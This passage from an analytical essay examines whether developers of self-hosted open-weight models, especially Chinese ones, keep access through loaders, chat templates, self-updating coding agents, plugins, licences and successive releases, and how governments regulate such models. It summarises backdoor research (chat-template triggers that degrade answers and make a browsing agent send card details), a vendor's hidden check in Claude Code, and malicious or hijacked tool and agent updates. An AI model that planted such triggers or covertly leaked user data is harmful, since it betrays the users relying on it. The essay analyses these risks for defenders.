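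ByteDance's power to withhold its help is the one most likely to survive. According to *TikTok's last stand*, a report on the Supreme Court hearing, TikTok's lawyer, Noel Francisco, argued that a separated company would need years to rebuild a team able to maintain the source code. He may have exaggerated, since he wanted to show that a sale was impractical. But the venture opened only about a year later, so it may still need ByteDance's help unless it took over enough of TikTok's engineers.

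A licence could give ByteDance, the former owner, further control. ByteDance could refuse to renew the licence or sue to stop the operator using the model, although it could not switch off a copy on Oracle's computers. Beijing might also influence the licence, since TikTok told the D.C. Circuit that Chinese law forbade the export of its algorithm without official approval. A one-off licence for a copy might be compatible with the 2024 law, but an agreement under which ByteDance kept supplying improvements would be hard to reconcile with the law's ban on "any cooperation" over the algorithm's operation.

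How much this matters depends on how quickly the copy goes out of date. A hospital can use the same frozen model to read scanned pages for years. A video service has to keep up with new jokes, songs and news, so an operator that could not retrain its model would probably start losing viewers much sooner.

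## Software around the weights: loaders, agents and plugins

Anyone who takes over TikTok's recommendation model also has to maintain a great deal of code. A downloaded language model needs much less, but its user still needs programs to load it, format its input and connect it to tools. These programs may contact a supplier every day even if the weights never contact their developer. If that supplier is also the model's developer, the second premise is true of the weights but not of the whole system the user runs.

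### Code that comes with a model

Many people load models with Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. It contains the calculations for common architectures, so it usually needs only the weights and some settings from a model's page. A developer with an unusual architecture can publish its own code beside the weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library will load such a model only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. The developer's code then runs on the user's computer, where it can normally do whatever the user's own programs can, including open a network connection.

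The user turns the option on once, but the developer can change the code afterwards. Suppose a laboratory's program loads a model this way every morning without pinning a version. On Monday the developer's code only does the calculation. On Tuesday the developer adds a line that sends every prompt to a server in another country. On Wednesday the laboratory's program fetches and runs the new code, even if the weights haven't changed. Hugging Face therefore advises users to pin custom code to a particular commit.

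The consent step has had a flaw. In September 2026 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, warned that some versions of Transformers saved one kind of custom code to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user declined, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk, and CERT/CC thought a later load might run it by mistake. Hugging Face disagreed, because the file's location includes the commit hash of its source, so loading a different model would not use that file. It rated the flaw 4.3 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency had rated it 7.8. Hugging Face's argument seems stronger unless somebody demonstrates such an accidental run. It fixed the flaw in version 5.17.0.

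A user can also download the wrong model. Hugging Face identifies each model by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that anyone can register the name of a deleted account. They did this with accounts whose models Google and Microsoft still offered on their cloud services, and uploaded their own models under the old names. When they deployed these models, they could run commands on the cloud systems that hosted them, although Google's system gave them access to little else.

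Users may not notice when a stranger takes over a model's old name. When a model moves to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so programs that use it keep working. If the old account is then deleted and a stranger registers it, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. The stranger gains something like an update channel that the original developer has given up. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could claim. Google now searches its catalogue for such models every day, but other users have to protect themselves by pinning a commit or keeping their own copy.

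### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. A chat template is a small program that puts a new conversation into that format, and the inference software runs it on every request. GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

A template can also add text to the model's input. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in 18 models by altering only their templates, in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the trigger, the altered templates made almost no difference. The results were similar across four inference programs.

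The researchers also ran 3,868 trials with models using tools. On one set of tasks, the backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with the most susceptible model and 19% with the least susceptible. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent completed a purchase as asked but also sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server. It sent the details in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

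Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared. Users can compare a template with the one the model's developer published. This check is useful because developers often release only full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that people run.

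The comparison would also flag harmless changes, such as safety instructions a company had added itself. It would miss a backdoor that a dishonest developer had put in the official template. Still, a reviewer can read a template line by line, which is impossible with billions of weights.

A chat template alone gives nobody ongoing access. It cannot change after the user has pinned the file, and it normally affects only what the model reads. A flaw in one loading program let templates run other code, but its developers fixed that in 2024. The browsing agent could send out card details because it had a tool that could access the internet.

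### Coding agents that update themselves

A coding agent works in a programmer's editor or command line, where it can read and edit source code and run commands. Many model developers make one. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, makes Qwen Code and Qoder.

According to Qwen's documentation, Qwen Code checks for updates and installs them each time it starts, unless the user turns this off. It also collects usage statistics by default. Qwen's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* describes these statistics as anonymous and optional, and they include the commands a user runs. The command-line version of Qoder also updates itself, shares usage data, and reports statistics about AI-written code by default, but users can turn these off.

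A company that uses Qwen Code with a model on its own server need not send its prompts to Alibaba, but Alibaba can still replace Qwen Code on every programmer's laptop the next time the program starts. Coding agents like Qwen Code seldom have kernel-level privilege, so Alibaba would have less power over the laptop than Kaspersky had. But a programmer's account often holds unreleased source code and passwords for the company's other systems, which a spy might value more than anything else on the machine.

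By default, Qwen Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. This protects the user from the model's mistakes, but not from Alibaba, because Alibaba can update the program that asks for approval.

Automatic updates are ordinary in software and usually make it safer, so none of this suggests that Alibaba intends any harm. But an agent can work with much less contact with its vendor. OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks* describes an agent program that by default sends only a daily request to check for a newer version, containing the program's version, the operating system and the type of processor.

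### The hidden check in Claude Code

The clearest recent case of a developer using this kind of access involves Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic. Many Chinese programmers use it, although Anthropic does not offer it in China. At the end of June 2026, a Reddit user who had been reverse-engineering the program reported a hidden check for Chinese users. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, traces the check to a version released on 2 April, whose release notes did not mention it.

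The check tested whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone, and whether a web address in use was on a list of 147. The list included Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and services that pass requests on to Claude. Claude Code then hid the result in the system prompt it sent with every request. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also replaced an apostrophe with one of three nearly identical characters, depending on which kind of address it had found.

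An Anthropic employee called the check an experiment, launched in March to stop distillation (training one model on another's answers) and unauthorised resale of accounts. The employee said the company had since found stronger protections and would remove the check in the 2 July version.

On that day, Alibaba told its staff that it had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks". *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the internal notice, which prohibited staff from using the program in the office from 10 July. People familiar with the matter said the notice referred to the hidden check. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, the South China Morning Post, so the paper was well placed to see the notice but is not independent. *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security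 concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that staff had to remove Claude models from company computers.

Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. It told employees to use Qoder instead, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities through distillation on a very large scale.

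The Chinese government soon took up the complaint. A warning in a vulnerability database run by its industry ministry described Claude Code as "a serious threat" that could send sensitive information to a remote server without consent. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were not supposed to be using the program.

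The check was a backdoor in the sense of a hidden behaviour with a trigger, but it did not let Anthropic into anyone's computer. With two date formats and four apostrophes, it could send at most eight different messages. Anthropic learned little from it compared with the prompts Claude Code was already sending. It should worry a customer that Anthropic put the check on users' machines through a routine update, aimed it at one country's users, and left it there for almost three months before outsiders exposed it.

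Claude Code's hidden check also shows a limit to comparing files. A ministry can detect a doctored copy of a model's weights by comparing its hash with those of other users' copies. But a program can have the same code for every user and still behave differently depending on who is using it. Someone has to study the code to discover this.

Alibaba's worry about Claude Code is much like the US government's worry about Kaspersky, and Alibaba responded by moving its employees from a program that Anthropic can update to one that Alibaba can update. In the ministry's database, by contrast, users were also offered the option of upgrading to a newer version of Claude Code, which meant accepting another update from Anthropic, the company accused in the database.

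### Plugins, tool servers and hijacked updates

Agents often get their tools from other people's software. A plugin adds functions to the agent itself, and a tool server is a separate program that the agent can call, for example to search a calendar or send an email. The tool server may run on the user's computer or on its operator's. If it runs on the operator's computer, the operator can change what the tool does at any time without sending the user anything.

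A user might approve a tool server just once. Qoder, for example, does not automatically approve the servers a project lists, and it stores the names of those the user has accepted in a setting. This is a sensible precaution, but a server's name does not specify a fixed version, and neither does a model's name on Hugging Face. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends signed files and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A signature would reveal tampering by an outsider, but not a change made by the tool's own publisher.

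The first fifteen versions of an email tool called postmark-mcp worked as described, but the next one, released in September 2025, secretly sent a copy of every email to the tool's publisher. Koi Security, the security company that discovered the change, estimated that people were downloading the tool about 1,500 times a week. The same publisher apparently released all sixteen versions, so the change doesn't seem to have involved a break-in.

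Outsiders have also tampered with updates to coding agents. In July 2025 Amazon officially released a version of its Q Developer extension in which an intruder had inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. The extension had more than 950,000 installations, though not all of them would have received that version. Amazon traced the intrusion to an access token with too many permissions, and said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from working. In February 2026 an intruder used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the coding agent Cline that installed OpenClaw without asking users. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

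These attacks did not depend on who developed the model. A company that ran Cline with pinned weights would still have received the unwanted program.

### The same weights in three offices

Suppose a firm that designs pumps for waterworks runs the same Qwen model in three offices. The weights are in safetensors files, and the hashes match.

The first office keeps the model on an isolated machine, with inference software from another supplier, and has pinned both. In the second, the model runs on an office server and the engineers use Qwen Code on their laptops with its default settings. The third office uses an agent from an independent group of programmers and lets the model browse the web. Alibaba's powers differ as follows:

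| Power | Offline and pinned | Alibaba's self-updating agent | Independent agent with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | None | Usage statistics; an update could collect prompts and files | None directly, but the model could send data to a website |
| Change | None | Can replace the agent at its next start | None, though websites can influence the model's answers |
| Single out | None | An update could act only on chosen users | Only by getting chosen text in front of the model |
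| Withhold | New models and corrections | Also fixes for the agent, or the agent itself | New models and corrections |

In the second office, a malicious update could make Qwen Code add instructions to the model's input or alter the pump designs after the model had finished with them. The server's hash check would still pass because the weights would be unchanged. Alibaba could also replace the weights if the laptops had permission to write to the server.

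Alibaba has no update channel to the third office, but the agent's maintainers do if the office installs their updates. The web adds a less reliable route, because a page containing a trigger or an instruction could make the model put confidential details into the address of the next page it requests. Alibaba could exploit this only if the model happened to read such a page, whereas an update to Qwen Code would reach the second office when someone there started the program.

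The second premise therefore holds fully only for the first office. In the second, Alibaba clearly has ongoing access, even though the firm hosts the model itself and could truthfully call it self-hosted. In the third, Alibaba has no ongoing access of its own, but it might regain some through the web.

### Closing the channels, and what it costs

A defender of the premise can reply that all this access comes through the software, and that the second office could remove it and keep the model. It could turn off Qwen Code's updates and statistics, or replace Qwen Code with an independent agent. The same weights would work as before, whereas Kaspersky's scanner depended on signatures from Kaspersky.

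This is a good reply, but the office has to close the channels properly. A setting in Qwen Code works only as long as Qwen Code enforces it. The Commerce Department saw the same weakness in Kaspersky's internal rules. A firewall that blocks the agent's connections is safer because the office controls it. Hugging Face offers an offline setting for the loader, for people who have already downloaded their weights.

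The main drawback of closing an update channel is that it also keeps out security fixes. An office that had frozen Transformers at version 5.16.1 would still have the flaw in the consent step. This matters less on an isolated machine that never loads a stranger's model than on a laptop that loads one every week.

The office could instead delay each update and test it first, as Ruter planned to do with its buses. A week's delay would have avoided the hijacked version of Cline, which lasted eight hours, but not Claude Code's hidden check, which lasted almost three months and did not appear in the release notes. To catch something like that, the office would need people who can reverse-engineer a program, and a small firm is unlikely to have them.

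Web access is harder to give up, because without it the model cannot look up a new safety standard or current software documentation. The office could allow only a short list of trusted sites, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and engineers would complain whenever it blocked a page they needed.

Unlike frozen weights, frozen software can also become outdated. The first office can keep its loader unchanged for as long as it keeps the same model. But if it later wants a Qwen model with a new architecture, the old loader may not run it, and the office would then have to accept new software along with the new weights.

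## The next release: how dependence forms around successive models

Alibaba cannot reach a hospital's pinned copy of Qwen on an isolated machine. After a year or two, though, the hospital may want a better model, and if its tests and software are built around Qwen and its staff are used to it, it will probably look at the newest Qwen first. Sharma thinks the developer's leverage comes from this, and that countries that adopt Chinese models become dependent because of "the next release they don't have" rather than the weights they have already downloaded.

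A developer could charge more for its next model, or refuse to supply it to a country it disliked, without having a backdoor in the copies already downloaded or any ongoing access to them. This would give it leverage over users if its old models soon became inadequate and users could not easily replace them with another developer's.

### How quickly a frozen model goes out of date

A self-hosted model falls behind as newer models improve, even though its weights do not change. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the top score among Chinese open-weight models, on an index combining several benchmarks, quadrupled in the 18 months to January 2026. A software company still using the best of these models from mid-2024 would by then have been competing with firms whose free model scored four times as high.

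A frozen model also keeps its flaws, such as a tendency to drop decimal points, and it has no information about events after its training. Users can partly make up for the missing information by adding new documents to the model's input. For example, a hospital could include this year's dosing guidelines with each question, but that wouldn't improve an old model's reasoning.

For some jobs, the next release matters little. According to an August report by Hugging Face, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on the site, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning, and people who need only that have little reason to wait for its successor. Dependence on the next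 release is a problem mainly for users who need a model close to the best available, such as companies that sell coding agents.

### What keeps users within a family

Suppose an insurer has fine-tuned a Qwen model to sort claims and wants to move to Google's Gemma. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning, rewrite prompts that its staff had adjusted to suit Qwen, and run its tests again. It might also have to change the code that processes the model's tool calls, because model families format these differently.

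But the insurer would also have to do much of this to move to the next Qwen. An adapter trained for one set of weights generally does not work with another, even one from the same developer. The insurer can reuse its old claims as training examples for any model family. Fine-tuning therefore ties users more closely to the model they already have than to the developer's next one.

Staying with Qwen still has advantages. The insurer's engineers know the family, and its software probably supports the new version already. Alibaba also releases models in many sizes, so the insurer could use a small one on its agents' phones and a large one on its server. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes how developers who adopt a family can attract more developers to it by publishing adapted versions.

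Chips could become a stronger tie than any of these. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual data format, which it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, ran on chips from Huawei and Cambricon from the day of its release. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's newest model working on the day it was released in spring 2026. If popular models came to run best on Chinese chips, a country that chose a free model might end up buying expensive hardware to run it.

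### Sharma's case about the system around the file

Sharma accepts that the telecom comparison fails for the weight file, which a user can copy and keep forever, but thinks it holds for everything Chinese companies sell around the file. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to its cloud service. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system consisting of DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure.

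Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. They write that open models do not necessarily free users from dependence on the maker, and that this dependence varies with how many parts of the system are bundled together.

These examples are good evidence of dependence on bundles but weaker evidence of dependence on model weights. An Egyptian ministry on Huawei's cloud depends on Huawei whichever model it runs there, even an American one. Sharma's argument holds only if the free model leads customers to the rest of the bundle, and so far that is more a strategy than an observed result. American companies also run training programmes and use free models to attract business, as Sharma acknowledges, and many African projects rely on American clouds.

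### The licence for Kimi K3

The licence is one part of the system that does come with the file. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that very large commercial products display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence goes further (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

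The full terms on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page exempt internal use, so a hospital that ran K3 for its own staff would need no agreement, however large its income. A company that built K3 into one feature of a product would not need one either, though it might have to display the model's name.

The clause still affects many users, because few can run a model of K3's size themselves and the rest need a host. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since nearly all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. An American firm that uses K3 on an American cloud therefore depends indirectly on Moonshot's agreement with that cloud. The clause gives Moonshot no technical access, and Moonshot would have to sue a host that ignored it. But a large cloud company would probably rather sign an agreement or drop the model than go to court.

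A host's terms may also be stricter than the licence. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers to use Kimi models or their output to build anything that competes with them, and can suspend customers it reasonably suspects of doing so. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so a firm that downloaded the file itself would be free to build such products.

Chinese developers have loosened some model licences and tightened others. Meinhardt and colleagues found licences loosening in 2025, when Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had restricted some of their 2024 models, released Qwen3 and R1 under standard licences that allow almost any use. Since then Moonshot has tightened its terms, and BestHub reports that MiniMax limited free use of its M2.7 model to personal, non-profit and research purposes. New terms come with new models, so a company that has Qwen3 can keep using it under Qwen3's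 licence, whatever Alibaba decides about later versions.

### How much developers build on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

Alibaba says its open-weight models have been downloaded more than 3 billion times. Rai reports this as a six-month total, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

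These figures measure downloads, not users. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company whose automated tests fetch a small model a hundred times a day adds a hundred downloads daily. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one. Counting this way inflates the figures for small models, which account for much of Qwen's lead.

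Counts of derivatives, the adapted versions that people publish, better indicate what developers build on. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Meta's Llama, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The two companies may be counting different things, since Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025 but more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. Hugging Face's own counts are also hard to reconcile. At 200 a day, developers would have added about 42,000 derivatives in the first seven months of 2026, which leaves almost no growth for the second half of 2025.

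Lambert and Brand used a stricter rule. They counted only derivatives that named a parent model on their list and had more than five downloads, and they excluded copies merely converted to run on personal computers. By this measure, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen.

DeepSeek has far fewer derivatives, about 6,000 by mid-2025, but people use its large models heavily. On the OpenRouter marketplace, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the tokens that went through open-weight models in January 2026. That figure covers only the ten most-used models each month and the customers of one marketplace.

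Kimi started from a much lower base. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) described its adoption at the start of the year as quite limited. Lambert and Brand later scored new models by dividing each one's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64 after a week and 9.55 after 90 days, so interest in it grew in the months after launch. By late May it had 11.7 million downloads, about half as many as DeepSeek's R1.

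### Cursor's coding models

None of these counts would include Composer 2, the best-documented commercial product built on Kimi. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding agent, released the model in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor wanted its own model because it was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Outsiders soon reported that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and Moonshot confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the American host Fireworks, under a commercial agreement.

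In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor adapted K2.5. Cursor first continued the model's training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, in a close imitation of the Cursor program. A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base.

In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, but according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor stayed with K2.5 and spent 85% of the total computing on its own training. In June, Cursor announced that it was leaving Kimi altogether. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division were training a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch, on over 100,000 chips. On 8 July, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship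 today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first joint model was about to launch.

Cursor used a Chinese model to reduce its dependence on two American suppliers, and about three months later announced that it would stop using that model. Few companies could leave in the same way, because Cursor had the support of SpaceX, which was buying it for $60 billion in shares and supplying the computing power. Most would have to adapt another open-weight model, which costs far less but leaves them relying on another developer.

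### A new release compared with a pushed update

The main difference between a new model and an update like the one that installed UltraAV is that a company with pinned weights gets the new model only when someone there decides to install it. Cursor, for example, decided to skip K2.6. The company also gets the same public file as everybody else, so the developer cannot easily target that company.

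A company that hosts its own model can take its time deciding whether to adopt a new release. For example, a hospital could run the old and new models on the same month of records and reject the new one if it misread more doses. If a problem appeared only later, the hospital could reload the old model. Kaspersky's customers could not safely go back to an old scanner without new signatures.

Over several releases, however, a developer regains some of the control it lost when it published the first file. Each release is another chance to plant a backdoor, which the Pentagon's lawyers feared Anthropic might do. The developer can choose triggers for people and events that were unknown when it trained the previous version. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 that September, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. A saboteur there would have had to wait between three and ten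 months for each new chance, whereas Kaspersky could have changed its search criteria the next day.

A new model may also bring new code. Moonshot instructs users who load K3 with the Transformers library to turn on the option that runs the developer's own code. Its instructions for two other inference programs don't include that option, so a careful user can avoid it by using one of those programs.

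Testing starts again with each version. If a hospital needs a month to test a model and adopts three a year, it will spend a quarter of the year testing. It could skip a version, as Cursor did, but a company that has to match its competitors can't keep skipping them.

The developer can also delay a release or stop publishing. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service for the first 11 days, so anyone who wanted it immediately had to send their prompts to Moonshot. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the most advanced weights. If the releases stopped, users would keep the models they had and would have months or years to find a replacement. Customers of a hosted model don't have that time. Rai mentions a brief ban in summer 2026 that cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

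### How hard it is to switch

Sharma thinks the dependence is still shallow, and compares a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter to a shopper, not a loyal customer. Sharma adds that getting a Chinese model to run on American chips takes "days, not years". That estimate is about changing chips, and does not show how long the insurer would need to move its claims system from Qwen to Gemma. Good measurements of such moves are hard to find.

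The history of Llama offers indirect evidence. Meta's models were the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024, but only 11% by February 2026. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter fell even faster, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. A newcomer can rise as quickly. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens in January 2026.

These figures probably make switching look easier than it is. OpenRouter's customers can often change models by editing a name in their code, and "zero" means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. New derivatives show what developers choose for new work, not whether they have moved their old systems. In May 2026 Llama 3.1 8B, then almost two years old, still had more downloads than any other model of about its size. Developers seem to start new projects readily on another family but keep many existing ones on the model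 they already use.

Developers also avoid committing to a single model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that startups and coding tools commonly support several models, both open and closed. Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases, according to Sharma, though Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 for its flagship model.

Leaving Chinese models altogether is easier at some model sizes than others. Users who want a model of 100 to 250 billion parameters can choose an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the runner-up in that range. There are fewer American alternatives among the largest models. In almost every month of 2026, the largest open-weight model came from a Chinese developer, and The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters were built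 on Chinese models.

A company that needs a very large open-weight model can switch from Kimi to DeepSeek or GLM if Moonshot raises its prices, but the Chinese government could restrict all three developers at once. Ethiopia had the same difficulty when it reduced its dependence on ZTE by hiring Huawei. The company could use a closed American model instead, but its host would then have all four powers.

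### Signs that the dependence had become serious

Serious dependence depends on how hard it is to switch models, which market share alone would not reveal. If nine in ten ministries used Qwen but could each leave within a month, Alibaba would have little leverage over them. A single ministry that needed three years to leave would be in a worse position. A government could test this by moving one working system to another model family and recording how long the move took, what it cost and how much accuracy was lost. If the same test took longer every year, dependence would be growing.

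Sharma suggests watching whether adapted models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese model families faster than users can migrate, and whether Southeast Asian developers stop using a mix of base models. Another useful sign is how long it takes to get a new Chinese model running on American chips. If that grew from days to months, leaving the model could mean replacing the hardware as well.

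Working closely with the developer would also increase dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report that at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had adopted localised DeepSeek models by March 2025. According to Chinese state media, these systems kept up a "feedback loop" that DeepSeek's team used to improve later models. A foreign ministry with this arrangement would be telling DeepSeek how it used the model, even if the weights ran on its own machines. It would also find it harder to leave DeepSeek, because the next version would partly reflect its own requests.

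The strongest evidence of dependence would be a case where a developer or Beijing used the next release to win a concession. For example, Moonshot might double its fees for hosting K3's successor and lose hardly any hosts, or a government might change its position on Taiwan after a Chinese official hinted that developers in its country would get new models late. Sharma's essay describes no such case. Its closest example is the K3 licence, which lets Moonshot bargain with cloud companies but leaves a ministry free to run the model for its own use.

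## How governments separate apps and hosted services from self-hosted weights

Moonshot's licence treats a cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 differently from a ministry that runs its own copy. Some governments' restrictions on Chinese AI make a similar distinction, while others cover the model wherever it runs. The difference usually depends on a few words in a definition. DeepSeek's R1 is a good test case because people can use it through DeepSeek's own app, on an American cloud such as Microsoft's Azure, or on their own machines.

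### Rules aimed at the service

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The order wouldn't affect a hospital in Milan that ran DeepSeek's R1 model on its own server, because the hospital would send those companies no data. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China, and asked them to consider removing it from their German stores. The request applied only to the app, so people in Berlin could still download the model weights.

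Both regulators enforce privacy law, which would have given them little basis for acting against model weights, since weights collect no data. Their silence therefore doesn't mean they thought the weights were safe.

Security agencies can act on broader grounds. In February 2025 Australia directed its government bodies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from their systems. "Products" could include a downloaded model, so an official who wanted to run R1 on an isolated machine would have to ask whether that was allowed. The Czech cyber security agency's July 2025 warning was clearer. It covered DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, but appears to exempt open models that an organisation runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. This exemption closely matches the second premise of the argument about self-hosted weights, that they give their developer no ongoing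 access.

### Rules that follow the developer

The US Congress took a different approach for the Pentagon. In December 2025 it passed a law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, that gave the defence secretary 30 days to order "covered artificial intelligence" off the department's systems. The term means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also includes AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports.

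This definition depends on who developed the model, so it covers R1 whether it runs in the app, on Azure or from a pinned file on an isolated machine. Contractors also may not use R1 for Pentagon work, but the section doesn't stop them from using it for other customers. The secretary can waive the ban for research, security testing, counterterrorism and critical missions, so the Pentagon can still examine R1 for backdoors.

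For other Chinese developers, the secretary only had to "consider issuing" similar guidance. Unless the secretary issued it, a contractor could use Qwen on a project for which the law forbade R1, even though neither model's developer has access to a self-hosted copy.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the section with the 2019 defence law that banned Huawei equipment. It also warns that the scope of "successor" is unclear. If an American company fine-tuned R1 to read aircraft maintenance logs and sold the result under its own name, it could argue that it developed the product, even though most of what the model learned came from DeepSeek.

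Congress used narrower wording for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA, a provision that seems to belong to the same act bans "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from their national security systems. A Senate bill for the rest of the executive branch uses almost the same phrase, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, but covers only an application or service that High Flyer or a company it owns developed or provided.

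The phrase resembles one in the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices, and it suits an app better than a model. R1 on Azure is a service, but Microsoft provides it. A file of weights may not be an application or a service. A lawyer could still argue that DeepSeek "developed" whatever runs on its weights, so an agency would be unwise to assume that either use is exempt.

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology is far broader. Its definition, in the text on the federal document site GovInfo, lists circuit boards, hard drives and cloud services, then adds "any other hardware, software, equipment, device". Under that definition, downloading R1 to a laptop might count as an import.

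Two proposals from 2026 try to deal with adapted models. One is the China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. An American firm that built an accounting program on Qwen could not sell it to these agencies, whoever hosted the model.

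The other proposal, section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, would ban models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), as well as models substantially derived from theirs. According to Zhou, derivation includes fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and distillation. NVIDIA's compressed copy of GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, would therefore count. Cursor's Composer 2 might count too, but Cursor could dispute that it is "substantially" derived, since Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model.

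Because the ban includes distillation, it could cover a model with none of R1's weights if its developer trained it on R1's answers. This has some technical basis, since CrowdStrike found R1's biases in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained this way.

The table applies each definition to the three ways of using R1.

| Rule | DeepSeek's own app | R1 on an American cloud | R1 on the user's own machine |
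|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin request, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Australian direction, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czech warning, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Apparently not, if it has no contact with DeepSeek |
| US defence law, section 1532 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US intelligence agency provision | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Proposed US section 1651 | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with adapted versions |

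### Washington after Kimi K3

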